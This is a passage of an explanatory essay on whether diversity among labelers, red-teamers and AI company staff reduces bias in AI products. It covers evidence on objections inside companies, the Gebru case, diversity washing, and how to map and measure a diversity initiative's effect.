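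Duan and colleagues think the discussions may have been too short. Pairs exchanged about three messages per item, and some workers never understood what their partner was looking at. The researchers also did not tell workers in the first experiment that their partner's training might differ, so workers lacked the visible cue of difference that seems to make mixed groups explain themselves more. Both experiments measured bias by accuracy, which also falls when people make random mistakes. *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about political content. For now, there is little reason to expect a two-minute chat between labelers to remove their biases.

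### Who tests for harmful output

Before releasing a chatbot, developers usually ask people to try to make it misbehave, a practice called red teaming. Testers decide what to try, so their knowledge and experience can affect the results more than labelers' can. Someone who has often heard a particular stereotype may know which innocent-looking question will bring it out.

The people who do this work may lack that knowledge. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites research showing that most testers employed by AI companies have limited expertise in language, culture, history, law or ethics, and that most testing is in English. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds that this kind of testing comes from military and computer security, and that thinking of harm as an attack tends to draw attention away from problems such as racial stereotypes and the poor treatment of minority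 dialects. For example, a chatbot can give worse answers to people who write in a dialect even when nobody is attacking the system.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 people in South Korea who had attended universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans regard such graduates as less able, and consider this a fair judgement of merit rather than prejudice. The participants drew on discrimination they had experienced to write questions, trying to make language models produce answers that repeated this stereotype.

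This shows that experience can guide testing, but not that it helps testers find problems others would miss, because everyone in the study was a target of the stereotype. A comparison group of graduates from prestigious universities, testing the same models for the same time, would have shown whether the two groups found different problems. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which testers from the stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. That is evidence about how severely people judge a problem once they see it, not about whether they would find it.

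In the clearest example cited, medical professionals who joined the testing of healthcare systems identified clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. This example concerns occupation, and there is still little direct evidence that testers of different races, genders or classes find different faults.

### When AI does the rating

AI models now do some of this work. Kirk and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers were increasingly using AI-generated training data, and Kim and colleagues report that recent research on red teaming has focused on automated methods because they are cheap and easy to scale. Neither group gives a figure for the share of ratings done by AI.

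If a company replaces five human labelers with five copies of one model, it will get much the same opinion five times. The company could try to vary the answers by asking the model to respond as, say, a 40-year-old Black woman with a college degree. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to do this. They trained Meta's Llama 3 language model on 2,614 people's ratings of qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety, 147,297 ratings in all.

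Adding a person's age, gender, race and education improved the model's predictions of their ratings when it had been trained on some of that person's ratings. Replacing those details with an identification number improved the predictions much more. Neither helped for people who weren't in the training data. The demographic details had helped mainly for people with an unusual combination of traits, because the combination identified the individual, so the model had learned how particular people rated and almost nothing about how groups did.

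The main experiments used a small version of Llama 3 that is old by late 2026, so newer models may do better. But if people with the same four traits often disagree, no model can reliably predict one person's judgement from those traits alone. Orlikowski and colleagues predicted people's ratings more accurately when they had earlier ratings from the same people, which suggests a more promising use of AI raters. A company would still need to recruit a varied group of people, but it could train a model on their ratings to predict how each of them would judge new material.

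Testers use invented characters too. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a method where AI tests other AI systems while playing people defined partly by race, religion, politics or wealth. It warns that these characters can become caricatures, and that the method "approximates perspectives; it does not substitute for them". For high-stakes uses, it recommends that someone with standing in the community portrayed review each character, or ideally help write it. With an afternoon of work, one person could then apply their knowledge to thousands of automated tests.

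### The cost of judging abuse against one's own group

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest that targets of hate speech should label it, but they acknowledge that the people best placed to recognise an insult may also be the ones it hurts most. A company that follows the suggestion gives the most distressing work to the people it was trying to include.

The Korean testers felt stressed and had negative thoughts about their own group, but they also felt empowered because they saw themselves as protecting others from harm. Kim and colleagues had warned applicants about offensive content and turned away seven whose answers to a questionnaire suggested symptoms of trauma. Each participant earned $38 for one session of two to two and a half hours. Workers who judge such material every day for months, without this screening, would probably find it harder, and those who depend on the wage may not feel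 free to stop.

An AI model could reduce the exposure by handling the obvious cases and passing only the doubtful ones to people. But if an insult is one that most people fail to notice, the model might classify it as harmless with high confidence, and no person would review it.

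## Whether objections inside a company change the product

A labeler changes a model by giving an answer. Most other people at an AI company who notice a problem have to get somebody else to act. They have to speak up, and their colleagues have to believe them. Someone then needs the authority to delay or change the release, and the time and money to fix the problem.

An objection can fail at any of these steps, so hiring people who notice more problems may change little. To use invented figures, suppose a team has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a fault, and each of the four later steps succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The team will then fix the fault about 7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.7⁴). Hiring that doubles the chance of noticing raises this to 14 per cent. Raising the success rate of each later step to 85 per cent, without hiring anyone, raises it to 16 per cent. In practice the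 steps affect one another, since people who expect managers to ignore them may say nothing.

### Speaking up

In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), Olson, Fischer and colleagues surveyed 217 software workers at more than 100 companies. Of these, 123 said their employer's software raised ethical issues, such as poor privacy or features that disabled people couldn't use. Within that group, 19 per cent rarely or never told senior colleagues what they thought, and 25 per cent could rarely or never intervene. Among those who answered a question about results, 27 per cent said their views rarely or never influenced the final product. Most of this last group therefore thought they had at least some influence, but the researchers did not check the products.

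Women were more likely than men to raise issues with senior colleagues, and Black respondents were more likely than White ones to say that their views had changed the product. But the two largest groups in the sample were 62 White men from richer countries and 61 Black women from poorer ones, so the differences may come from where people worked rather than from their race or gender.

The effect of an objection also depends on what it is about. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected the ethical concerns of 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them for *It's about power*. They recruited people who had such concerns, so the study can't show how common they are. One engineer reported a possible safety fault in software for construction cranes, and the company investigated eagerly and found a data-entry error. Another suggested that a virtual-reality product offer a range of skin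 colours and work for people with one hand, and was told that "nobody asked for it". A third worked for a payday lender and saw no point in complaining, because the only remedy was to close the business.

An objection about bias can resemble any of these. A soap dispenser that doesn't detect dark skin is plainly faulty, and its maker has a reason to fix it. But an engineer who objected to using cost as a measure of illness would have been questioning what the customer wanted to buy. So the biases that take the most insight to notice may also be the hardest to get a company to fix.

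Widder and colleagues found that money worries and insecure immigration status limited what engineers felt able to do. Regret seems common. In a survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo, more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

### Being believed

People may discount an idea because of who had it. The most extensive evidence comes from universities. *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science* (Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015. Software identified the main concepts in each thesis and recorded any pair that no earlier thesis had linked, such as "HIV" and "monkeys". The researchers then counted how often later work used the same pair. About half of the new pairs never appeared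 again.

Women and non-white students introduced more new links than men and white students, but other scholars took up each of their links less often. The pattern was less consistent for race than for gender. Students whose gender was rarer in their discipline had their ideas taken up less, but the number of people in a discipline who shared a student's race had no clear relation to uptake.

Students whose gender was in the minority also gained less from successful ideas. When their ideas had a typical level of uptake, they were 4.3 per cent less likely than students of the majority gender to become research faculty. When uptake was much higher, the gap was 15 per cent.

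Prejudice is one possible explanation. Another is that students of the underrepresented gender linked slightly more distant ideas, and other scholars take up such ideas less often no matter who proposes them. Hofstra and colleagues found that this explained part of the difference in uptake, but a career gap remained after they accounted for it. They had no independent measure of how good the ideas were, and they inferred race and gender from names. A direct test at an AI company would give managers the same report of bias under different names and compare their responses.

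Managers may also reject an objection because it isn't backed by numbers. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. One former intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged said the team had to show that ignoring a harm would lose the company more money than slowing its platform down. The intern never saw anyone do so.

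Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* that relying on numbers makes AI ethics look legitimate while pushing lived experience aside. For example, a trans employee who knows that body scanners keep flagging their friends has useful information but no error rate to report. Managers need to tell widespread faults from isolated ones, and other people can check a measurement. But managers could treat the employee's account as a reason to run a test, instead of expecting the employee to provide the results.

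Some managers don't think the subject concerns them. Ali and colleagues spoke to a director who had never consulted the company's fairness team and said ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), whose title abbreviates "responsible AI", describes similar resistance at one technology organisation. The researchers had planned to improve its checklists and audits, but found that getting staff to engage with them was the more pressing problem.

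### Authority over a release

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people who worked on fairness and related problems at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Eleven did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Several said that colleagues listened to them because they were senior. One volunteer, a data scientist, had seen ethical problems but said that "more senior people are making the decisions". If a programme hires people from underrepresented groups only into junior jobs, they are therefore likely to have trouble getting colleagues to listen to them.

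Ethics staff can have the same trouble, even though raising problems is their job. Those Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly found product teams friendly but had no authority to require changes. Product managers controlled the schedule, and senior managers wanted frequent launches. Teams often asked for advice only after training a model, when a serious change would delay its release.

Ethics staff relied on persuasion instead. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This sometimes worked, but the outcome depended on which team had the problem and who happened to know whom. Frequent reorganisations then broke up these relationships, and the intern had three different bosses in three months.

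Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80 per cent said they had made at least one recommendation that nobody carried out. The figure is the share of auditors, not the share of recommendations that companies ignored.

### Time and money for the repair

A manager can accept an objection and still not fix the fault. If the training data are the problem, someone has to pay for new data or labels, and then for another round of training and testing. Ethics staff sometimes had to ask product teams to pay for this from the teams' own budgets.

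*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI, published up to August 2025. More than 120 of them mentioned that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other development work. Workers often had time for only a superficial check for bias, and senior managers resisted fixes that would cost money or delay a launch.

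That figure is a share of studies, so it doesn't show how many companies have the problem. Most of the studies relied on interviews, often with people who do this work and have good reason to notice a lack of support. Only two of the 161 ran controlled experiments.

The review also found improvement. Studies published since 2023 describe specialist jobs and regular tests for fairness, while earlier ones tended to describe individuals acting on their own initiative. The working conditions that Rakova and colleagues found in 2019 are therefore probably less typical now, although the newest studies still report complaints about staffing and deadlines.

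### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Timnit Gebru as evidence that raising ethical problems is risky, especially for people from marginalised groups. Gebru, a Black computer scientist and co-author of *Gender Shades*, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020.

The dispute began with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a research paper that Gebru wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google was already using these models in its search engine. The paper argued that they consume a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from collections of text too large for anyone to check, and write so fluently that readers may think the models understand what they write. In November 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from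 it.

Gebru asked who had criticised the paper and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, complaining about how the company treated underrepresented staff. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and said parts of this email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

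Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the researchers had allowed only a day for an internal review that required two weeks. He also said that the paper ignored recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. Some colleagues replied that these reviews normally checked for confidential information, not how thoroughly a paper covered earlier research.

More than a thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that the episode had led some employees to question their place at the company, and promised to review what had happened. In February 2021 Google announced changes to how it handled departures and reviewed research. On the same day it fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who had been searching company messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google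 said Mitchell had taken confidential files. The paper came out the following month, and Gebru later founded an independent research institute.

The case shows that a respected expert with a senior job in AI ethics can still lack the final say over a paper, let alone a product. We can't tell from it how often companies punish critics, or whether Google would have treated a white man differently in the same dispute. The dispute was about publishing criticism, not stopping a release, so we also can't tell whether Google acted on any of the paper's points. The effect on other employees could be larger than the effect on any one system, since people who see a well-known colleague lose her job may keep quiet, whichever account they believe.

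The letter of protest also shows that employees can apply pressure together. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes 150 documented collective actions by technology workers and examines several successful campaigns. Because these campaigns were chosen for their success, they show that organizing can work, but not how often it does. In Gebru's case, the protesters got an apology and new procedures, but Google did not reinstate her.

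### Start-ups that gave something up

Companies sometimes bear costs for ethical reasons. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed AI start-ups in early 2021 for *Ethical AI Development*, a Brookings Institution working paper. They received 225 responses, a 6 per cent response rate, and based most of their results on 160 firms.

| What the start-up reported | Share of 160 firms |
|---|---|
| Had a set of ethical AI principles | 58% |
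| Turned down business because of its principles | 23% |
| Stopped using some training data because of its principles | 21% |
| Dismissed an employee for not following its principles | 7% |
| Hired a female or minority programmer | 69% |
| Considered race or gender when selecting training data | 46% |

More than half of the firms with principles had given something up for them in at least one of the three ways in the table. This is evidence that such principles are not always for show. But the answers came from founders and other executives, who had an interest in looking ethical, and firms proud of their record may have been more willing to respond.

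The survey also doesn't show that objections from staff caused these decisions. Almost half of the firms had fewer than 11 employees, so the person who noticed a problem may often have been the founder, who could drop the data without anyone else's approval. At a large company the same decision might need approval from several people, none of whom had seen the problem.

Bessen and colleagues recorded hiring a female or minority programmer as an ethics-related action, separately from the costs of following principles. A firm could answer "yes" after hiring one woman, and the question did not cover what she worked on or whether anyone listened to her.

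Firms that had made such a hire were somewhat more likely to have considered race or gender when selecting training data (correlation 0.21). The new programmers may have encouraged this, but the survey didn't record whether the hiring came first. Firms that worked with another technology company to get data were also more likely both to have made such a hire and to have considered race or gender, so those partnerships may explain some of the correlation. The survey didn't measure whether the firms' products were biased.

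Outside relationships were more clearly linked to costly decisions. After adjustment for size and location, firms with such a data partnership were 23 percentage points more likely to have turned down business. Firms that had already made changes to comply with the European Union's data-protection law were 18 points more likely to have stopped using some data. These are correlations too, but they fit what happened after *Gender Shades*, when public pressure led companies to fix their programs.

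### What authority adds to presence

Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop for people interested in responsible AI. Several groups there recommended that individual employees, oversight committees, investors and board members share the power to veto an AI system. The groups did not test this proposal.

A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies with a similar system, in which teams had to assess a product's likely effects at the start and a committee had to approve any use the company considered sensitive. These interviewees mostly liked the system and thought it caught problems that would otherwise have been missed. This is modest support, because it rests on a few people's opinions rather than a comparison of products.

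A veto prevents bias only if whoever holds it can recognise how a system might fail. A committee that saw nothing wrong with using cost to measure illness would have approved the algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs. Blocking that algorithm altogether might also have done harm by keeping some very ill patients out of a helpful programme, whereas changing what it predicted removed most of the measured bias. The power to require changes may therefore often be more useful than the power to cancel a product.

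Protected time means making the work part of someone's job and judging their performance on it. The volunteers in Rakova and colleagues' study had trouble explaining their extra work in performance reviews. Deng and colleagues report that some companies now assess staff partly on how well they document their models, and that this has helped keep the work going. Better documentation doesn't remove bias, though it may help people find it.

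An escalation route lets an employee take a problem past a manager who has rejected it. Some organisations in Rakova and colleagues' study let staff go to senior management or an internal review board. That doesn't help if the people at the top already know about the problem and prefer to do nothing, as seems to have happened with the face-recognition software that British police used. Deng and colleagues cite proposals for routes outside the company, but say it is still unclear how charities, journalists or other organisations could support them.

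People will use these routes only if they think it is safe. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that he had left a company because he expected to end up as its whistleblower and saw nothing to protect him. He was a white man, and other interviewees thought the pressure was often worse for people from marginalised groups. A company can't judge its protections by counting complaints, because a rise could mean that more is going wrong or that people are less afraid to report problems. It would learn more by comparing the later pay, promotions and departures of people who complained with those of similar colleagues who didn't.

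## How diversity initiatives become performative

A company that gives employees the power to change a product has to spend time and give up some control. It gives up much less of both by announcing a diversity programme. Unless someone has explained how the programme should affect the product, it is hard to show that it has had no effect.

Imagine a company whose speech-recognition software makes twice as many errors for speakers of a minority dialect. It promises fairer AI and starts a mentoring scheme for women and ethnic minorities. A year later, it reports that 300 employees have taken part and that women's share of technical staff has risen from 22 to 25 per cent. Both figures may be accurate, and good news for the people concerned. But nobody in the scheme works on the speech data, and the company hasn't repeated the test that found the errors. Because it measured only participation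 and headcount, it can declare success even if the software is no fairer.

Diversity initiatives can become performative without anyone being dishonest. Personnel staff count participants and hires because those are the numbers they have. Partnership on AI notes that organisations have often kept their diversity and AI teams apart, with little contact between them. The people who run a mentoring scheme may therefore never see the AI systems' error rates, and the engineers who see them may not know that anyone expected mentoring to reduce them.

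Counting hires can mislead even about the workforce, because it leaves out departures. In 2020 Google recruited more people from racial minorities in the United States. But its index of how fast employees leave, where 100 is roughly the company average, rose by 36 points for Black women, to 146, and by 25 points for Native American women, to 148.

### Crediting and dismissing diversity too soon

When nobody states how a diversity initiative is supposed to reduce bias, people can misread the evidence in either direction. Suppose the speech company's error rates fall in the year of the mentoring scheme because engineers bought better recordings. An executive who believes diversity reduces bias may credit the scheme. If the error rates stay the same, a sceptical executive may cancel the scheme and conclude that diversity doesn't work, even though the people it promoted had no say over the speech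 data.

Published arguments make both mistakes. Partnership on AI's background material on diversity in AI teams lists biased systems, such as mortgage software that charged Black and Latino borrowers more, then cites research linking diversity to accurate decisions, innovation and profit. It says many experts think such findings could apply to technology teams. But the profit studies are weak evidence even about profit, and none of these outcomes is bias in an AI system. The material also warns that a "superficially created team" may lack the understanding needed to prevent harm, which is a good reason not to assume the general findings apply to technology teams.

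In the Columbia experiment, engineers' identity made no detectable difference to the bias of their code, but this doesn't show that diversity has no effect in general. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga warn that vague claims about diversity tend to be either uninformative or "easily falsifiable". "Diversity reduces bias" is easy to falsify because one null result contradicts it. The Columbia result doesn't contradict a narrower claim about who chooses the training data, because the researchers supplied the data.

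### Two meanings of "performative"

Critics who call an initiative performative mean that it is a show for an audience. Philosophers use the word in nearly the opposite sense. J. L. Austin, who introduced the term, used it for utterances that perform the act they name, as when someone makes a promise by saying "I promise" in the right circumstances.

The feminist scholar Sara Ahmed builds on Austin's meaning of "performative". In *The Nonperformativity of Antiracism* (2006), she uses "nonperformative" for statements that sound as if they commit an institution to something but don't bring it about. A diversity statement that critics would call performative is therefore nonperformative in Ahmed's terms.

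Austin thought performatives fail when something about the circumstances is wrong, as when a person apologises insincerely. Ahmed makes the stronger claim that commitments can "work" because they fail. Once a university has declared that it opposes racism, its managers can treat the declaration as proof that complaints of racism are mistaken. When Korean students at Royal Holloway, a college near London, complained of racist attacks and a poor response, a spokeswoman replied that the college "prides itself on its levels of pastoral care".

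Ahmed draws on interviews with diversity staff at ten British universities and on her own experience. A law passed in 2000 required public bodies to write race equality policies, and Ahmed helped write one that described racism at her university. An official equality body praised the policy. The head of the university then congratulated staff on how well they had done, treating a document about the university's failings as evidence of its success.

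*How Not to Do Things with Words* (Ahmed, 2016) uses a case at one university to show that an institution's decision can have no effect. The university required three people on every hiring panel to have had diversity training, and a committee decided to extend this to all internal members. The head of personnel said there was no money for it, and the proposal that went to the university's council left out the change. After an outside member protested, the council adopted the stricter rule. Colleagues still said that three was enough, even when the diversity officer offered to show them the minutes, and the officer said that "sometimes you just give up."

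These accounts show how a commitment can replace action, but not how often it does. It is also hard to tell whether a commitment blocked action or failed to produce any. The head of personnel gave an ordinary reason for the inaction, a lack of money. Even if the university had obeyed the rule, it might have hired much the same people, because training was among the least effective programmes in the studies of American workplaces.

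### How programmes affect belief in discrimination

Ahmed's argument implies that a visible commitment to diversity makes people less willing to believe complaints. Kaiser, Major and colleagues tested this in *Presumed Fair* (2013), which reports six experiments with White Americans, three of them with men only. Some participants saw a sign that a company cared about diversity, such as a policy, a training course or an award, while others saw a neutral equivalent.

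In one experiment, 66 men saw a list of 40 applicants to a company, in which every man had a female counterpart with identical qualifications. The company then shortlisted seven men and three women. Participants were less willing to side with women who sued the company if they had read that its managers took a course called "Fostering Women's Success" rather than one called "Fostering Employee Success". The table gives average ratings from five of the experiments.

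| Participants | Sign of commitment to diversity | Judgement | With the sign | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 men | Training course | Would side with women suing over hiring (1–7) | 2.57 | 3.23 |
| 39 male students | Policy and training | Company discriminates by sex (1–10) | 6.85 | 8.53 |
| 55 men | Magazine award | Women's lawsuit over pay and promotion is valid (1–7) | 4.22 | 4.87 |
| 150 adults | Policy | Black employee's complaint is valid (1–7) | 4.35 | 4.79 |
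| 53 people with management experience | Listing their own employer's diversity efforts | Black employee's complaint is valid (1–7) | 3.50 | 4.86 |

The students in the second row saw figures in which women earned 81 per cent of what equally qualified men did. Both groups remembered that the men earned more, so the diversity policy seems to have changed how they interpreted the gap, not whether they noticed it. In the fourth row, participants who had read the policy also liked the employee less.

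The remaining experiment, with 243 adults, was the largest and found the smallest effect. Participants rated a company's treatment of minorities as slightly fairer if they had read its diversity statement (4.63 against 4.33 on a seven-point scale). Among those told that the company had promoted 28 per cent of White staff and 10 per cent of minority staff, the difference was not statistically significant by itself. The experiment with 150 people found the next smallest effects. Small samples often exaggerate effects, so the larger gaps in the table may be overestimates. The result in the first row is also right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

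The effect also appears among women and some Latino people. Brady, Kaiser and colleagues found in *It's fair for us* that women judged a company fairer to women if it offered diversity training, even when its hiring disadvantaged them. Another study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Workplace Diversity Initiatives May Mask Discrimination*, found that diversity awards influenced Latino participants who already thought society was just, but generally not those who doubted it.

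Judges may respond similarly. Kaiser and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,000 American civil rights decisions over 35 years, in which judges increasingly accepted a diversity programme's existence as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it worked. Kaiser and colleagues don't think employers should scrap these programmes, but they want decision makers to look at data on who gets hired and promoted.

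### Diversity washing

Investors can make the same mistake. *Diversity Washing* (Baker, Larcker and colleagues, 2024) compared what American public companies said about diversity with the gender and racial makeup of their workforces. The data cover nearly all such companies from 2008 to 2021, with 47,334 observations, each describing one company in one year. The researchers counted words about diversity in financial filings and used estimates of workforce makeup based on online profiles and employees' names.

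The average number of diversity words companies used rose fivefold over the period, while their workforces became only slightly more diverse. Companies with more women and non-white staff talked about diversity more, but the makeup of the workforce explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how much companies said. Companies where women's share of staff was 16 percentage points higher, the typical difference between companies, used on average less than a quarter of an extra diversity word a year.

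To identify companies that talked too much, Baker and colleagues ranked every company on both measures each year and subtracted one rank from the other:

|diversity washing = percentile for diversity words − percentile for workforce diversity|

A company in the 80th percentile for words and the 30th for diversity scores 50. The researchers call any company with a score above zero a "diversity washer", a label that by construction covers about half the sample. It includes a company in the 51st percentile for words and the 50th for diversity, although a one-point gap doesn't suggest that the company is deceiving investors.

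Washers' odds of incurring a penalty for discrimination in a given year were about 38 per cent higher than other companies', though such penalties were rare, occurring in only 2.6 per cent of the observations with data. Yet washers received better ratings for social responsibility and attracted more money from funds that invest on that basis.

A year later, washers' workforces were slightly less diverse than those of similar companies that had started at the same level. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that washers were announcing improvements they hadn't yet made. The gap was 0.07 percentage points, or seven people in a company of 10,000. Among junior staff, whose makeup a company can most easily change by hiring, the gap was about 0.7 points. When the researchers looked specifically at talk about gender and women's share of staff, they found no significant change in that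 share. The main finding is therefore that the talk did not predict improvement; the evidence that it predicted decline is weaker.

Many of the study's results also disappear when each company is compared with itself in other years instead of with other companies, so it is harder to say that diversity washing caused the penalties or the better ratings. A company can also lower its washing score by saying less about diversity. Companies that stopped publishing diversity reports in 2025 gave critics fewer claims to check, but this did not make their hiring fairer.

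Studies by Kaiser and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues show that people and investors may accept a display of commitment as evidence of how a company treats its staff. The display could plausibly also make them less likely to suspect the company's software of bias, but neither study tested this or measured an AI product.

### What it costs the people hired

A company that hires one Black engineer and expects its products to become fairer is asking for something no one person could do. Stinson and Vlaad point out that no individual has the experience to represent every group a product might harm, and that companies often expect employees to do this on top of their technical jobs. A token employee with no allies and no power can change little, but the company can still point to that person when critics complain.

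Extra diversity work can damage a career. Suppose an engineer spends four hours of a 40-hour week checking colleagues' designs for anything offensive, interviewing minority applicants and speaking at recruitment events. Her manager may compare her technical output with that of colleagues who did none of this work. Ahmed (2009) recalls in *Embodying Diversity* that both academics on the team that wrote her university's race equality policy belonged to ethnic minorities. The university received the praise, and the people who had described its racism had to listen to the congratulations.

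If the product doesn't improve, the company may blame the new employee or diversity itself, since nobody specified what else had to change. Stinson and Vlaad say the strain can drive people out of the field, and cite reports of companies that denied resources to diversity staff or dismissed those who were too effective. These are mostly individual testimonies, so nobody knows how common such treatment is. But it would be consistent with Google's figures, in which some of the groups the company was trying to recruit were leaving fastest.

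### When the charge is unfair

A diversity programme can be worthwhile even if it changes no products. Mentoring, for example, might help a capable engineer win a promotion that prejudice would have denied her. It is fair to call such a programme performative if the company presents it as a remedy for biased products, but not if the company promised only to open its jobs to more people and has done so.

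Even an empty commitment can be useful. Ahmed learned from her interviews that when organisations describe what they are doing, staff "can show they are not doing what they are saying". An employee who objects to a biased product can quote the company's principles to a manager, which is easier than persuading the manager that fairness matters.

How much this helps depends on whether anyone can enforce the commitment. The diversity officer had the council's minutes, but colleagues ignored them. According to Baker and colleagues, American courts have dismissed nearly all lawsuits against companies for failing to live up to their diversity statements, treating the statements as promotional talk. About three-quarters of their observations with policy data showed a diversity policy with no target. An employee could hold a company to "We will publish error rates by dialect before each release"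 much more easily than to "We value every voice," because anyone could see whether the company had published them.

### The argument from justice

AI jobs bring money, status and influence, and people the field has excluded deserve a fair chance at them even if no product improves. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga consider the ethical and political reasons for diversity more fundamental than any gain in performance.

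The business case values diversity only as far as it helps a company perform. Critics object that this treats a uniform workforce as normal and makes marginalised people justify their presence by being useful. Companies rarely ask whether hiring another white man will make a product less biased. The business case also makes people's place at a company depend on research findings. If a better experiment found that women's presence made no difference to products, a company that had relied on this argument would have no reason left to remove the barriers that women face.

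Stinson and Vlaad accept the argument from justice but doubt that it will persuade people in AI. They conclude from online arguments and leaked company documents that many engineers see fairness as irrelevant to technical work. They therefore emphasise that diversity leads to better knowledge, and treat fairer hiring as a welcome side effect. This may be good tactics, though people who argue online or write angry memos may not be typical engineers. It is also risky, because the evidence that diversity improves products is much weaker than the case for treating applicants fairly.

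Justice can also require giving people a say in systems that affect them. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest that Black, Latino and Indigenous communities should have more than their proportional share of places in public deliberations about software that predicts reoffending, because the criminal justice system has harmed them disproportionately. But they warn that taking part may lead a community to trust the software more, which is harmful if the consultation was for show.

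### The objection to preferential treatment

Some people oppose diversity programmes because they want hiring to be fair. If a company chooses between two applicants partly by race or sex, the one it rejects is penalised for an injustice he may have had no part in, and the one it hires may not have suffered much from it. Stinson and Vlaad, who support diversity programmes, concede that those for women often benefit mainly middle-class white women. Preferential hiring can also lead colleagues to assume that anyone from the favoured group was hired because of the preference, including people who would have got the job anyway.

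This objection applies to preferences, and has much less force against advertising more widely, making offices accessible or removing irrelevant requirements. Targets fall somewhere in between, depending largely on the reference population. Suppose companies want to hire 500 people from 1,000 equally qualified graduates, of whom 210 are women, matching women's share of American computer science degrees. If every company aimed for half, roughly women's share of the general population, they would need 250 women, more than there are. One company could still reach that target by attracting women from its rivals, but they could not all reach it without recruiting outside the pool or lowering their standards for women. A target of 21 per cent would require neither. Stinson and Vlaad suspect that the former Google engineer who attacked the company's programmes confused these reference populations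 when he claimed that greater diversity meant hiring unqualified people.

Defenders of preferences reply that ignoring race and sex isn't neutral if the selection process already undervalues some applicants. If interviewers score women five points too low, adding five points corrects their scores. This reply is persuasive where an employer has measured such a bias. Without a measurement, nobody knows whether the adjustment corrects an unfairness or creates one. Some defenders would go further and use preferences to make up for past exclusion, which again raises the question of who should bear the burden.

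The hope of less biased AI adds little to the case for hiring preferences. A company that needs knowledge of a dialect, or of how body scanners treat trans travellers, can require it and test every applicant for it. People from the affected group will often do well on such a test. The company also avoids hiring someone for their identity and then expecting knowledge that nobody asked about.

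## How to map and test a pathway

An organisation can check whether a diversity initiative works by listing every step between the initiative and the product, then measuring each one. For example, a fictional lender has six people building a model that predicts who will repay a loan. Some applicants belong to savings clubs, whose members pay into a pot each month and take turns receiving it. The model counts these payments as debts, so it turns down club members who would have repaid. Nobody on the team has used such a club. The lender starts advertising jobs through credit unions in neighbourhoods where the clubs are common, hoping someone who knows them will spot the fault.

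### A map for a loan model

| Step | What should happen | Measure | Likely moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative | More people who know the clubs apply for jobs | Applications and job offers from the new source | Pay, and the lender's reputation in the area |
| Composition | Some of them join the loan team and stay | Members of this team who know the clubs | Whether managers put them on this team or another |
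| Noticing | Someone sees that the model counts club payments as debts | Faults that members list privately | How much of the design the team may question |
| Speaking up | That person tells the team | Share of privately listed faults that reach a meeting | How the team leader treats criticism |
| Decision | A manager approves a change | Share of reported faults that lead to an approved change | Deadlines, and who controls the release |
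| Change in the model | Engineers correct how the model treats the payments | Wrongful rejections in a test, before and after | Quality of the data |
| Change in outcomes | More club members who would repay get loans | Loans and repayments among club members | Whether loan officers override the model |

Noticing and speaking up need separate measures. If the lender counted only the faults that came up in meetings, it couldn't tell a team that noticed nothing from one that noticed plenty and kept quiet. It could ask each member to write down concerns before the discussion, then compare what they wrote with the minutes. To find out how many faults people miss, it could plant a few faults in a practice version of the data.

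The lender also has to measure wrongful rejections before it changes anything. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), a study of practitioners, lists a uniform team among its warning signs of bias. It also notes that a system is hard to evaluate when testing leaves out fairness and the company has no policy against bias.

### How the steps multiply

Suppose that after the new hires arrive, the team has a 0.5 chance of noticing the fault. If it does, the chance that someone speaks up is 0.6, the chance that a manager then approves a change is 0.4, and the chance that the change works is 0.5. These figures are invented. The chance that the team repairs the fault is:

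|0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06|

If the old team had a 0.2 chance of noticing the fault, the chance of a repair was 0.024. The initiative has made a repair two and a half times as likely, but 94 of every 100 such faults would still reach customers.

Doubling the chance of approval to 0.8 doubles both results, to 0.12 for the new team and 0.048 for the old one. The gap between them also doubles, from 3.6 percentage points to 7.2. Giving the team more authority therefore makes the diversity initiative more effective.

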